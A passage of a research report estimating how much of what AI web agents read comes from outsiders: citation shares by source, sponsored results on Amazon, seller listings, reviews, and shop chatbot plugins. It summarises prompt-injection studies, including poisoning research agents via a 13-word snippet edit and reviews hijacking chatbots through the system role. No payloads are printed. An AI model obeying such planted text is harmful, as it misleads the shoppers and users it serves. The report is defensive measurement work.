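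The most detailed evidence on the later steps comes from *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026). They sent 651 questions about American home internet to GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, 13 times over 11 days. OpenAI's interface for developers reports the model's search queries and the addresses they returned. On average, the searches for one question returned 26 pages, and the answer cited three. All 22,315 cited addresses came from the model's own searches. The model cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its search results and 3.5% of those in places 11 to 20.

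The mix of sources in ordinary Google results is a poor guide to these lists. For the model's own queries, 97% of the pages it retrieved were missing from Google's top 50, although about half of their websites appeared there. Google's own AI products also differ from its ordinary results. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that the links in AI Overviews, the summaries on Google's results pages, overlap by less than 50% with the top ten ordinary results. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) describes a study of 11,500 queries that compared ordinary Google results, AI Overviews and Gemini. On average, two of them shared less than a fifth of their combined sources.

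A group's share of citations equals its share of the returned pages only if the model cites the group as readily as everyone else:

*c* = *rq* / (*rq* + (1 − *r*)*q*′)

Here *c* is the group's share of citations and *r* is its share of the returned pages. The model cites a fraction *q* of the group's pages and a fraction *q*′ of the others. For Reddit pages in ChatGPT, *q* and *q*′ differ greatly.

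### Reddit in ChatGPT's results and in its citations

*Why ChatGPT Cites One Page Over Another* (Linehan, 2026) reports that ChatGPT often retrieves Reddit pages but rarely cites them. The study covers 1.4 million ChatGPT 5.2 prompts and was published by Ahrefs, which sells software for improving search rankings. It dates the prompts to February 2025, probably a mistake for 2026, since that model didn't exist in early 2025.

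ChatGPT labels each URL with the channel it came through, and one channel is a dedicated Reddit feed. The citation rates below are Linehan's, and the two columns of shares are calculated from them.

| Channel | Addresses returned | Share of all returned | Citation rate | Share of all citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General search | 25.6 million | 54.6% | 88.46% | 96.6% |
| Reddit feed | 16.2 million | 34.6% | 1.93% | 1.3% |
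| News | 3.9 million | 8.4% | 12.01% | 2.0% |
| YouTube feed | 1.0 million | 2.0% | 0.51% | 0.02% |
| Academic | 0.2 million | 0.4% | 0.40% | Under 0.01% |

The Reddit feed supplied more than a third of the addresses and about one citation in 75. Both shares are minimums for Reddit as a whole, because the first row includes Reddit pages that arrive through general search. The figure of 67.8% that often accompanies this finding is Reddit's share of the addresses that ChatGPT did *not* cite, not the share of searches that bring up Reddit.

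The Reddit feed probably supplies less than 34.6% of what ChatGPT reads, because ChatGPT probably never opened many of the addresses its search returned. If each returned address gives the model about 25 words of title and snippet, and each page it opens gives it 1,000, the feed supplies about 3% of the words it reads when it opens only the pages it cites, and about 35% when it opens every page. The true figure is probably closer to 3%. Only about 15% of the uncited addresses came with a snippet, so for most Reddit threads the model may have seen little more than a title.

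Other systems cite users' posts about as often as they retrieve them. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested three open-source research agents on 176 questions and counted the pages from eight platforms: Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora. These agents search repeatedly and write a report with sources.

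| System | Platforms' share of pages retrieved | Platforms' share of pages cited |
|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| STORM | 18.7% | 18.6% |
| OmniThink | 23.4% | 18.9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | Unknown | 12.1% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Unknown | 0.4% |

OpenAI's 0.4% is three citations out of 748. Given Linehan's numbers, that low share doesn't mean OpenAI's agent read almost nothing by the public. Chen and Koudas found that GPT-5.4 nano was also less likely to cite Reddit threads than other pages. When a thread and another page had the same position in the list, the odds of the model citing the thread were 0.30 times as high.

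Citations can also overstate what a model used. Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, found that nearly 40% of the sources listed by four Chinese AI assistants left no trace in the text of the answer. The search logs that could show which sources a model used may be incomplete. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI removed pages from its logs before releasing them, since 7% of the addresses its models cited were missing from them.

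### The 86% that brands are said to control

Yext sells software that businesses use to manage their websites and online directory listings. In October 2025 it announced, in *86% of AI Citations Come from Brand-Managed Sources* (2025), that marketers already control most of what AI answers cite. It had collected 6.8 million citations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity during July and August, which *AI Doesn’t Rank, It Cites. And 86% of Its Sources Are Brand-Managed* (2025) splits into four groups.

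| Yext's group | Share of citations |
|---|---|
| Businesses' own websites | 44% |
| Listings | 42% |
| Reviews and social media | 8% |
| News, forums and other sources | 6% |

The 86% is the sum of the first two rows. One passage of the press release also includes reviews and social media in that figure, but adding them would bring the total to 94%. A listing is a business's entry on another company's platform, such as MapQuest, TripAdvisor or the health site WebMD. The business may supply the description and opening hours, but the platform owns the page, so the listing is hosted-party content.

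Yext's "control" means control by the business that wants customers to find it. For someone whose agent is looking for a dentist, the 42% from listings consists of entries that many competing dentists can edit. Forums made up 2% of the citations, and together with listings, reviews and social media they come to 52%, so about half of the AI citations in Yext's data lead to pages where outsiders write. That doesn't mean outsiders wrote half of the text, since a directory page also contains the platform's menus and ratings.

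Yext's newer *AI Citation Analysis Spring '26 Update* (2026) covers 23 million citations from the last quarter of 2025. The split is nearly the same, with 46.9% for websites and 43.7% for listings. The update adds Claude, which drew 15.0% of its citations from reviews and social media, compared with 3.4% to 7.0% for the other three systems.

Yext's questions favour listings because the company asked about particular places where its customers and prospective customers do business, in retail, finance, healthcare and food service. Directories exist to answer questions like "Best dentist near me". An agent researching "Which headphones suit people who wear glasses?" would find fewer listings and probably more reviews.

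Zhen and colleagues, who work for a Beijing company, found almost the reverse in China. Of their 160,860 citations, 12.9% went to brand and official sites and about 69% to news media, industry portals and social media. Chen and Koudas found a similarly wide split between ChatGPT and Gemini on the same set of questions. In 90 days of answers about home internet, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to internet providers' own sites, while 83% of Gemini's went to third parties, including 13% to Reddit.

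### Retail searches and the 27%

GrowByData, which tracks companies' visibility in search, counted 5.4 million citations in Google's AI Overviews for American retail searches between April and June 2026. Balami reports in *Reddit gets 7% of retail AI Overview citations* that eight platforms where users post accounted for 26.98% of these citations. YouTube had 13.81%, Reddit 7.06%, Facebook 2.37% and Instagram 1.59%, and the other four together had about 2%.

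YouTube accounts for more than half of the total, but it may not belong in the group, because a manufacturer's own product video counts the same as a customer's complaint. Without YouTube the share is 13.2%. The count also omits Wikipedia, smaller forums and the reviews on shops' own pages, which would raise the share. GrowByData didn't track the sites of shops and brands, so its data can't show whether Yext's 44% would hold for retail searches.

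In clothing searches, only 292 of Reddit's 45,200 citations were visible without scrolling, so an agent that works from screenshots would miss almost all of them unless it scrolled. It would still see the summary that Google's model wrote partly from those threads. A record of who wrote each element would list Google as the summary's author, so a Reddit user's claim about a jacket can reach the agent as Google's own text.

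### Reddit's rise and fall

Two marketing firms report opposite trends in Reddit's share of AI citations between October 2025 and January 2026. In Conductor's *Reddit AI Citations Are Dropping. Here's How Brands Win the Visibility Back*, the share across AI models fell from 2.02% to 1.01%. In Search Engine Land's *AI citation data shows there is no universal top source for brands*, Jen Cornwell of the agency Tinuiti reports that it grew by at least 73%.

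Tinuiti and Conductor measured different things. Tinuiti tracked only prompts from people close to buying something, across nine industries and seven AI products. Conductor gives Reddit's share of all the citations in its data and doesn't name the models.

Reddit's combined share of citations could depend heavily on the mix of models sampled. Tinuiti found that in January Reddit supplied 24% of Perplexity's citations, 0.1% of Gemini's and more than 5% of ChatGPT's. Reddit's share would be about 2.5% in a sample with one Perplexity citation for every nine from Gemini, and about 12% in a sample split evenly between the two. If the mix changed during those four months, Reddit's combined share could have fallen even while its share rose on every model.

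The number of citations per answer was changing too. Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* tracked a fixed set of prompts and found that ChatGPT went from 3.9 citations per answer in November to about 12 in early December, then back to about 9 in January. If the number of Reddit citations per answer had stayed the same, the rise to 12 would have cut Reddit's share by two-thirds, but in Seer's data that share nearly tripled between November and February. Seer is also a marketing agency, but its fixed set of prompts makes this better evidence than a total whose makeup only its publisher knows. Reddit probably did gain share on shopping questions that winter, but Conductor's figures can't show whether it lost share on other questions.

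These trends may already be out of date. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from 3.83% in late July and early August 2026 to 0.52% by mid-August, according to the tracking firm Promptwatch. Promptwatch couldn't rule out a fault in its data collection. Over the same weeks, Reddit's citations in AI Overviews fell by 11%, which suggests that most of the drop was specific to ChatGPT or to how Promptwatch measures it.

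All of these companies sell marketing services or the software that marketers use. Yext, which tells businesses that listings matter, sells listings management. Conductor's article on how brands can win citations back from Reddit ends with an offer of a free trial. This doesn't show that the counts are wrong, and most of the firms describe the limits of their data fairly candidly. But they chose questions that matter to their customers, and few publish them.

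### Counts with less to sell

The best sample of ordinary searches still comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew, a nonprofit research organisation, recorded the browsing of 900 consenting American adults in March 2025. In April it reran the 68,879 different Google searches they had made and saved the first page of results for each. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together supplied 17% of the links in the ordinary results and 15% of the sources in the AI summaries. Reddit alone supplied about 5% of each, according to The Decoder's reading of Pew's chart in *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*.

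Unlike the marketing firms' prompts, these were searches people had typed for their own reasons. The main weakness is that Pew saved at most three sources from each summary, although 88% of the summaries had three or more. The data is also more than a year and a half old, and Google has changed its AI summaries since.

The share is lower for questions about public affairs and health. Allaham and Diakopoulos (*Synthetic Sources?*, 2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Wikipedia, Reddit and YouTube together received 5.7% of the citations, with 3.6% going to Wikipedia, 1.6% to Reddit and 0.5% to YouTube.

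*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, 2026) sorts sources by how hard it would be for an attacker to publish on them. Its "low-barrier" group contains platforms where anyone can post and websites that people run themselves without an editor. In May 2026, the researchers asked AI models about the policies of 13 American and Japanese political parties. GPT-5 took at most 0.1% of its citations from the low-barrier group, while Gemini 2.5 Flash took 12.9% for the United States and 17.2% for Japan. The study comes from Keio University and a Tokyo company, QueryLift, and newer models have since replaced both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

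Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech report the highest independent figures, 17% to 23% of the pages retrieved. They chose topics likely to bring up users' posts, including restaurants, dating apps and cancelling a subscription, so their range is a reasonable guide for searches seeking advice from other customers but too high for searches in general.

The researchers also show why a small share can matter. On many topics, the same few pages came back however the question was worded. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 of its product-comparison questions. The researchers then simulated an attacker who adds about 13 words to the search snippet of one recurring page, without changing anything on the live web. When the search returned that page, the open-source agents recommended or mentioned the attacker's invented product in 38% to 51% of their reports. All three agents ran on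 GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, so a current one might do better. An attacker on the live web also can't be sure that the search engine will use the added words in the snippet.

### Why the counts disagree

| Count | Questions | AI system | Sources counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yext | Local businesses | ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity | Forums only | 2% |
| Yext | The same | The same | Forums, reviews, social media | 10% |
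| Yext | The same | The same | All of these and listings | 52% |
| Balami | Retail | Google AI Overviews | Eight user platforms | 27% |
| Pew Research Center | People's own Google searches | Google's AI summaries | Wikipedia, YouTube, Reddit | 15% |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Politics, health, environment | Four chatbots | Wikipedia, YouTube, Reddit | 5.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Topics with many users' posts | Gemini Deep Research | Eight user platforms | 12.1% |
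| Zhang and colleagues | The same | OpenAI Deep Research | Eight user platforms | 0.4% |

Yext's figure ranges from 2% to 52% for the same citations, depending on who counts as an outsider. On the search engine's own results page, it would be 100%, because every listed site is an outsider to the search engine.

The type of question makes a smaller but still large difference. In GrowByData's retail searches, which used the same search engine and definition throughout, Reddit's share ranged from 1.94% for flowers to 12.46% for musical instruments. Instrument buyers want other players' opinions, while few people discuss flowers before ordering them. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit supply 15% of the sources in Pew's everyday searches and 5.7% in the set on politics, health and the environment, though the two sets also cover different AI systems. The difference was smaller in Yext's data, where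 reviews and social media made up 4.5% of citations for factual questions and 6.8% for matters of opinion.

The sources cited in an AI answer depend at least as much on the AI system as on the question. On identical questions, Gemini's research agent cited user platforms about 30 times as often as OpenAI's. Some of these differences arise because sites choose which crawlers to admit. By late January 2026 Amazon was blocking nearly 50 named bots, including all three of OpenAI's crawlers, and Walmart overtook it in ChatGPT's citations. Amazon still led all other shops in Google's AI Overviews, because it admits the crawler used for Google's ordinary search.

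For an agent doing everyday research through Google, the best available figure is that 15% to 17% of links go to the large user platforms. This leaves out directories, smaller forums and reviews on shop pages. An agent that relies on OpenAI's search may read more of Reddit than that or much less, and we can't tell which from its citations.

### Paid results

None of these counts includes advertisements. Pew reported on ordinary results and AI summaries, and the marketing firms reported on citations. The share of a general search page taken up by advertisements must vary widely by query, since "car insurance" attracts many advertisers and "height of the Eiffel Tower" attracts very few.

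A hypothetical results page with four ads and ten ordinary results is 29% paid, counted by listing. Adding a row of eight product ads raises that to 55%. An agent that opens the search engine in a browser would receive whatever ads the page contains. A defence that hides frames from unrelated companies probably wouldn't remove these ads, because the search engine puts them into its own page.

Agents that call a search tool get a list of results instead of a search page, and the evidence suggests that the list contains few or no labelled ads. Linehan's five channels don't include one for advertising. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested used Serper, a service that passes Google's results to other programs, and the study describes only addresses and snippets. Chen and Koudas also don't mention ads among the sources that OpenAI's interface returned. But none of these researchers were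 looking for ads, and a provider could mix paid results into its general search channel without labelling them. A researcher could check by running the same shopping queries through a tool and a browser on the same day and looking for the browser's ads in the tool's list.

Paid influence can also reach an agent through ordinary search results. *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026) examined AI answers about a Japanese election and found that 46.4% to 60.9% of the citations were to the press, a category that includes both articles journalists chose to write and articles someone paid for. In Seer's data, 16.6% of ChatGPT's two million citations went to addresses containing "best" or "top". Some of these pages are rankings in which a company puts its own product first. Because the company pays a writer instead of the search engine, the page has no advertising label and doesn't go through Google's checks on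 ads.

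## Product listings, reviews and sponsored placements

Shopping sites look ordinary in Iqbal's element count, where 22.3% of the elements on an average page come from other companies, but text written by sellers and customers is counted as the shop's own. If sellers and customers count as outsiders, shopping is probably the everyday task where outsiders write the most, after reading email and forums.

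### Who writes a listing

A listing is the title, pictures, feature list and description of one product. On a marketplace, the seller normally supplies all of these, and the platform adds the price box, delivery estimate and buttons. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Amazon reported that 61% of units sold came from independent sellers. The share has stayed between 60% and 62% since the start of 2025. It excludes Whole Foods, Amazon's grocery chain.

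Unit sales are a poor measure of how much listing text independent sellers supply, because a phone charger that sells a million units has one listing, and so does a charger that nobody buys. Consumers' Checkbook, an American consumer group, reports that Amazon itself offers more than 12 million products and independent sellers another 300 million. By that count, independent sellers would account for about 96% of products. An agent comparing products reads many listings and buys from one, so the independent sellers' share of the listings it reads is probably between 61% and 96%. Amazon's search favours products that already sell well, which pulls the share towards the lower figure.

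Even when Amazon buys a product from a manufacturer and sells it itself, the manufacturer usually supplies the description. Amazon is clearly the author only for its own brands, so outsiders may well have written over nine-tenths of the product descriptions on the site, though that is a guess. On eBay and Etsy, which exist to host other people's sales, outsiders write practically every listing. On the site of a small shop that makes and describes its own goods, outsiders write none of the product descriptions.

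### Are sellers outsiders?

Sellers count as outsiders under this report's definition. Some people would object that sellers are unlike anonymous commenters, because shoppers come for the sellers' goods and the platform has a seller's account details, can delete a listing and can close the account. The platform also has its own reasons to police sellers. In the test shop that Wang and colleagues used, every type of planted instruction aimed at a shopper or a seller also harmed the platform in at least one way, for instance by getting an agent to do something it had no authority to do.

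Sellers can be considered outsiders because almost anyone can become one. An account on Amazon's per-item plan has no monthly fee. When Consumers' Checkbook searched Amazon for "sunglasses", every product on the first page came from a brand its researchers had never heard of, including FEIDUSUN, DANAMY and Pro Acme. A company must apply for a trademark before it can register its brand with Amazon, but a meaningless string of letters gets approved faster than a name that resembles an existing brand. Trademark registration establishes who owns a name but does little to check whether the owner is honest.

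Agents may have been reading a listing for weeks by the time a platform deletes it, and the seller can then try again under another name.

Wang and colleagues treat sellers as possible attackers, but their results suggest that sellers are as much at risk as shoppers. The attacks most likely to succeed harmed sellers by skewing reviews, manipulating ratings, or cancelling or inflating orders. Attacks on shoppers succeeded in about half of the runs, and the agent usually still finished the shopper's task, so the shopper would have had little reason to check what else it had done.

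The stronger argument is that sellers are outsiders, but that doesn't mean a defence should hide their text. To choose a dishwasher, an agent needs to read details such as its width of 60 centimetres and its noise level of 42 decibels. It can treat these as claims about the dishwasher and refuse to follow any instructions in the same description. Whether the claims are true is a separate problem, as it was with fake reviews.

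### Paid results in shop search

Most marketplace shoppers find listings through the search box, and some results appear there because a seller paid. Paid placement changes which outsiders' text gets read first, but it doesn't increase the share of the page that outsiders write, because paid results are listings like any others.

Dash, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Sponsored is the New Organic*, measured how common sponsored results were in 4,800 searches on Amazon's sites in the United States, India, Germany and France. In 4,000 of them, they searched all product categories, as most shoppers do, using the same 1,000 queries in each country. That kind of search stops after 306 ordinary results, so to see further down the ranking they ran another 50 popular queries in each country inside a chosen category, in four different weeks. A program collected every page of results from a private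 browser window, keeping the delivery address and time of day as constant as possible.

The headline finding is that nearly 30% of the results were paid. But the percentages in the study match the number of paid results divided by the number of *ordinary* results, which overstates the paid share of the whole. These are the figures for the searches in all categories, with the share recalculated:

| Country | Ordinary results | Paid results | Paid divided by ordinary | Paid share of all results | Searches with a paid result first |
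|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 258,446 | 84,951 | 32.9% | 24.7% | 91.5% |
| India | 230,432 | 64,881 | 28.2% | 22.0% | 77.7% |
| Germany | 272,978 | 92,646 | 33.9% | 25.3% | 91.9% |
| France | 240,510 | 64,545 | 26.8% | 21.2% | 88.4% |

Over all 4,800 searches, the paid share was about 21%.

Those shares cover every page of results, but about 70% of Amazon's customers never go past the first, so the order of the results matters more than the total. Usually two or three paid results came before the first ordinary one. Dash and colleagues found that in the American searches of all categories, 46% of the paid products at the top of the page were missing from the first three pages of ordinary results. So payment often puts a seller's text in front of an agent that would otherwise never have seen it. Sometimes it only repeats text, as in a search for baby wipes where the first paid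 result was also the second ordinary one.

Paid placement also matters to an agent told to find a good price. In 53% of the American searches that began with paid results, those results cost on average at least 1.5 times as much as the same number of top ordinary results.

According to Dash and colleagues, Amazon sells sponsored placements only to sellers eligible for the "buy box", the default offer on a product page. Eligibility requires a decent service record, so an attacker with a new account would first have to earn eligibility or take over an account that already has it.

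### Newer counts of the paid share

A more recent count comes from *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025), which studies how sellers' pricing software behaves when it also bids for ads. Zhao and Berman's program searched Amazon for more than 2,000 keywords every three hours and recorded the first page of results. In most categories, 12 of the 60 positions on that page were paid (20%), and in electronics, six of 22 were (27%). The study focused on Sponsored Products, the format that accounts for about 78% of what sellers spend on Amazon ads, so these counts may leave out banners and videos.

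Consumers' Checkbook found a much higher share. Its researchers searched Amazon for 50 products in one day, without logging in, and found that on average 54% of the first 25 items displayed were paid placements. For an electric toothbrush, 15 of the 25 were paid. Adding a brand name to the search lowered the average only to 44%, and repeating many of the searches on phones and while logged in made little difference. The page is undated, but it cites Amazon's results for mid-2024.

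The two counts disagree less than they seem to. Zhao and Berman found most of the paid positions near the top of the page. If all 12 fell within the first 25, paid results would make up 48% of those 25, close to the 54% that Consumers' Checkbook found. The rest of the gap could come from formats that only one count includes, such as a box of several products under a single "Sponsored" label.

The share of paid listings an agent reads therefore depends on how far down the page it goes. An agent that receives the whole results page as text gets all 60 listings, about a fifth of them paid. If an agent works from screenshots and stops after a few rows, half of what it sees may be advertising. The median human shopper considers 15 products, according to research that Zhao and Berman cite, and an agent that did the same would read a larger proportion of paid text than one that read everything.

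Using the shop's own controls would also help. When researchers at Consumers' Checkbook filtered Amazon's results to a single brand, most but not all of the paid items disappeared.

Revenue figures are weak evidence of whether the paid share has changed since. Amazon took in $19.64 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, 11% more than a year earlier, and $78.0 billion over twelve months (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%*). The total includes commercials on Prime Video and ads on other companies' sites, and Amazon doesn't break it down. Revenue can also grow without more ad slots if advertisers pay more per click.

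Amazon's percentages can't be assumed to hold for other shops. Consumers' Checkbook found a growing number of paid listings at CVS, Home Depot, Lowe's, Target, Walgreens and Walmart, but they didn't dominate the results. It gives no counts for these retailers.

A defence that removes ads would probably look for the word "Sponsored", but Amazon's history suggests that this is unreliable. According to The Markup's *How We Analyzed Amazon's Treatment of Its Brands in Search Results* (2021), Amazon had labelled most of its own-brand and exclusive products in the top position "featured from our brands". They were marked as a "sponsored result" only in the page's code, so an agent reading the code would have classified them differently from one reading a screenshot. Amazon said that these were merchandising placements, not advertisements. Researchers differ too, as Dash and colleagues give such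 a placement as an example of a sponsored result, whereas Consumers' Checkbook left Amazon's own brands out of its tally. These placements aren't outsiders' text, though, because Amazon owns the site.

### Reviews on a product page

In a random sample of 100 online shops, described below, only 41 let customers post reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on their product pages. The sample consisted mostly of small shops that had installed a particular chatbot, so reviews are probably much more common among large retailers.

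Products differ widely in how many reviews they have. In Dash and colleagues' data, the median product had 57 ratings in the United States, 51 in Germany, 29 in France and 8 in India, but nearly half of the sponsored products at the top of the American search results had at least 1,000. Some of those ratings must be stars without text, so these figures are upper limits on the number of written reviews.

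The page itself normally displays a selection and puts the rest behind a link. The reviewers' share of the words is then

*s* = *kL* / (*kL* + *N*)

where *k* is the number of reviews the page displays, *L* is their average length in words and *N* is the number of words by everyone else. Take the invented headphones page from the start of this report, which had 1,800 words of reviews and 3,200 words by others. At 40 words each, that is 45 reviews, and the reviewers' share is 36%. If the platform displayed only eight of them, the share would drop to 9% and the page would shrink from 5,000 words to 3,520. All outsiders together, including the seller and the advertisers, would go from 66% of the words to 52%.

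The platform's choice of *k* matters more than the number of reviews. A product with 20,000 reviews and one with 50 can have the same amount of review text on their pages. The total number matters when an agent clicks the link to all the reviews, as a careful agent would if the shopper had asked about battery life or wearing glasses.

Because pages display only a selection of reviews, products with few reviews are also easier to attack. An attacker's review of a product with thousands of reviews has to rank high enough to be displayed, which may require votes from other accounts, while a new review of a product with eight will probably appear straight away. The median Indian product in the sample had eight ratings, so a large part of a marketplace's catalogue is easy to attack in this way. Fewer shoppers visit those products, but an agent looking for the lowest price may well open one.

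### Shop chatbots that repeat reviews

Review text can also reach an agent without being identified as a review. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied the chatbots that small businesses add to their websites. A shop owner can install one as a *plugin*, a ready-made add-on that connects the site to a commercial language model such as GPT-4. Many of these plugins include a crawler that copies the site's visible text so that the chatbot can answer questions about the products. The researchers examined whether the crawlers separate the shop's own words from its customers'.

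They first had to find plugins and the sites using them. A search for "ChatGPT Chatbot" in the plugin directory of WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites, returned 116 results. They dropped plugins that had fewer than 50 installations, didn't use a language model, used one only to write articles, wouldn't run on their test site, or couldn't be customised with a site's content. That left seven, and they found ten more that work on any website through search engines and comparison blogs.

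Each plugin leaves a recognisable trace in a page's code, such as the plugin's folder name. The team searched the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl for these traces and found them on 10,417 websites, about 0.027% of the domains in that crawl. The April 2025 edition had 17,474 such websites. Common Crawl suits this search because the trace is already in the code the server sends.

A trace in the code doesn't prove that a chatbot works, so the team checked 200 of the sites by hand in September 2024. Of these, 195 were online and 180 still had the trace. A chatbot was visible on 162 and answered questions on 125 (62.5% of the 200). Several of the broken chatbots had run out of OpenAI credit.

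Kaya and colleagues then tested the 17 plugins by installing each one on their own WordPress site, which they filled with product pages from popular shops. The crawlers of 15 plugins collected third parties' text along with the shop's, without marking which was which.

How a plugin passes this text to the model also matters. Developers can label each message they send to a model with a role. Model makers train their models to give the most weight to *system* messages, which are meant for the developer's instructions, and the least to the output of tools. Seven of the plugins put the crawled text into system messages, so a customer's review would get the weight meant for the shop owner's instructions. In controlled experiments where a plugin had broken the separation between roles, planted instructions got the chatbot to do unrelated work, such as writing code, in 25% to 100% of cases, compared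 with 0% to 25% when the separation was intact.

The researchers wanted to find out how often real shops had exposed their chatbots to reviews, but they didn't want to post anything hostile, so they checked whether the chatbots' answers contained details from existing reviews. They randomly picked 100 online shops with a working chatbot from the most popular plugin, which includes an automatic crawler. Of these shops, 36 displayed reviews. For each one, the researchers read some of the reviews and asked the chatbot up to five questions, such as why a certain customer had complained about a certain product. In 13 of the 36 shops, the chatbot gave specific details that could only have come from the reviews.

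That is 13% of the sample, or 36% of the shops that had reviews to repeat. With only 100 shops sampled, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. The 13% may be an undercount, since several chatbots declined to discuss individual customers but may still have had the reviews. Crawlers can also pick up outsiders' text from sources such as embedded social media feeds, guest posts and support threads.

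The result applies to online shops that run one plugin, though people sometimes quote it as if it applied to online shops in general. A very small share of websites run any of the 17 plugins. The researchers put the number of online shops in their collection at around 1,100, and 13% of that is about 140. They reported the weaknesses they found to the plugins' makers, and the maker of the most popular plugin has fixed a related flaw that let visitors forge earlier parts of a conversation.

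The finding matters for shopping agents because a chatbot's reply can hide who wrote the text it is based on. Suppose an agent opens a shop page and asks the shop's chatbot whether a jacket runs small. The answer may rest on a single review, or on an instruction hidden in one. In the page's code the reply belongs to the chatbot, so Iqbal's recorder would attribute it to the plugin company or to the shop. A defence that masks the reviews would probably leave the reply visible. Deleting the review from the page might not help either, because the plugin keeps its own copy of the text until the crawler's next visit.

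### Product feeds and retailers' interfaces

This assumes that the agent reads web pages meant for people. A retailer can instead send product data to the agent's maker in a *feed*, a structured file with one entry per product and separate fields for the title, price, stock and description. Google has long used feeds from shops to fill its shopping results, and OpenAI published a feed format for ChatGPT in 2025. A retailer can also offer an *interface*, a set of functions that a program can call, such as "search the catalogue" or "add to basket". Feeds and interfaces may be the only way for some agents to get a shop's product data, since large shops sometimes block bots they haven't approved.

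The hand-written shop functions in Baya, the 2026 agent by Chow and colleagues described earlier, left out the page layout and any adverts. Its programs mostly reduced reviews and descriptions to values that ordinary code could compare.

A chatbot plugin is also an interface supplied by the retailer, but it removes far less. The table compares the routes, mostly by inference from how each works. Only the last row's entry on reviews is based on a measurement.

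| Route | Seller's description | Reviews | Paid placements | Other companies' adverts and widgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open shop page | Present | Those displayed by default | Present | Present |
| Product feed | Present | Only if the format has a field for them | None on the page, but whoever ranks the products could sell places | Removed |
| Functions, as in Baya | Mostly reduced to values that code compares | Read only if the program asks for them | Removed unless the search function includes them | Removed |
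| The shop's chatbot | Mixed into the answers | Mixed into the answers at 13 of 100 sampled shops | Up to the shop | The chatbot is itself such a widget |

A shopping agent reads text written by sellers whichever way it gets product data. On a marketplace, a data feed would contain the same text that sellers wrote for the page. A price field that accepts only a number can't hold an instruction, but a description field can, and the agent has to read the description to recommend a product.

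A feed can raise outsiders' share of the text while reducing the amount they write. In the invented headphones example, outsiders wrote 3,300 of the page's 5,000 words. A feed entry might contain 800 words from the seller and another 50 for the price, stock and delivery. Outsiders would then have written 94% of the text instead of 66%, but about three-quarters fewer words. All 800 would come from one seller, whom the platform can identify, rather than from dozens of reviewers, question-askers and advertisers.

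An agent that read only the feed would usually not learn whether the headphones hurt people who wear glasses, because sellers rarely mention that kind of thing. To find out, it would have to go back to the open page or to a reviews field, which again includes text written by customers.

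## Estimated shares for different kinds of task

Shopping made up a tenth of what people asked Comet's agent to do in its first months. Yang, Yonack and colleagues, most of whom work for Perplexity, studied the company's own logs from July 9 to October 22, 2025 (*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, 2025). They picked 100,000 users of the agent at random and used a classification model to sort all of these users' requests by topic. On 1,000 requests that people had labelled by hand, the model's topic matched theirs 89% of the time.

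| Topic | Share of requests | Largest parts | Leading sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 36.2% | Documents and forms 7.8%, accounts 7.4%, email 5.7% | Google Docs, Gmail |
| Learning and research | 20.8% | Courses 12.9%, research 7.9% | Coursera, Cisco's netacad.com |
| Media | 15.8% | Social media and messaging 6.7%, video 3.2% | YouTube, Instagram |
| Shopping | 10.0% | Goods 8.9%, services 1.0% | Amazon |
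| Jobs | 7.1% | Professional networking 3.6%, job search 3.5% | LinkedIn |
| Travel | 6.7% | Flights and transport 2.7%, lodging 1.8% | Google Maps, Booking.com |
| Other | 3.4% | | |

The sites agents visit are a better guide to how much outsiders can write than the topics of the requests. Sixteen sites received 64% of the requests, counting all email services as one site and all messengers as another. Email, LinkedIn, YouTube, Instagram, messengers, X and Facebook, which consist mostly of other people's messages and posts, received 36.5%. Amazon, Google Maps and GitHub, where sellers, businesses, reviewers and programmers supply much of the text, received another 7.5%. So at least 44% of the requests took the agent to a site where outsiders write much of the text. Google Docs, Notion and Canva, which mainly hold the user's own work, received 14.6%.

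Agents also did much more looking than buying. Of the requests about goods, 72% involved searching or filtering products, 58% involved summarising or analysing product information, 20% involved putting something in the basket, and at most 5% included a purchase. Lodging was similar. The agent analysed information about places to stay in 67.5% of requests and booked one in 5.5%.

### Limits of the Comet data

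Yang and colleagues counted a request only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application. A question that Comet answered just by searching the web didn't count, so research probably makes up more than 7.9% of what people ask. The sample also excludes business accounts and consists of early adopters. People who had access before Comet opened to everyone in October were a third of its users and made two-thirds of the agent's requests.

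The logs record one site per request because the agent worked in a single web environment at the time, so they can't show how an agent divides its reading between a search engine, three shops and a forum. The site shares are also slightly inconsistent. Amazon has 3.84% of all requests in the goods-only breakdown but 3.46% in the overall list, and Coursera's two figures differ by a similar proportion.

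There is little else to check the mix against. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) covers Codex, which OpenAI originally designed for software development, so its users' requests are a poor guide to browsing. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can call, notes that there is limited evidence on which environments agents access.

### Adding up the pages in a task

The outsiders' share of everything an agent reads in a task is an average over the kinds of page it visits, weighted by how much it reads on each:

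*S* = Σ *w_k* *s_k*, where *w_k* = *n_k* *L_k* / Σ *n_j* *L_j*

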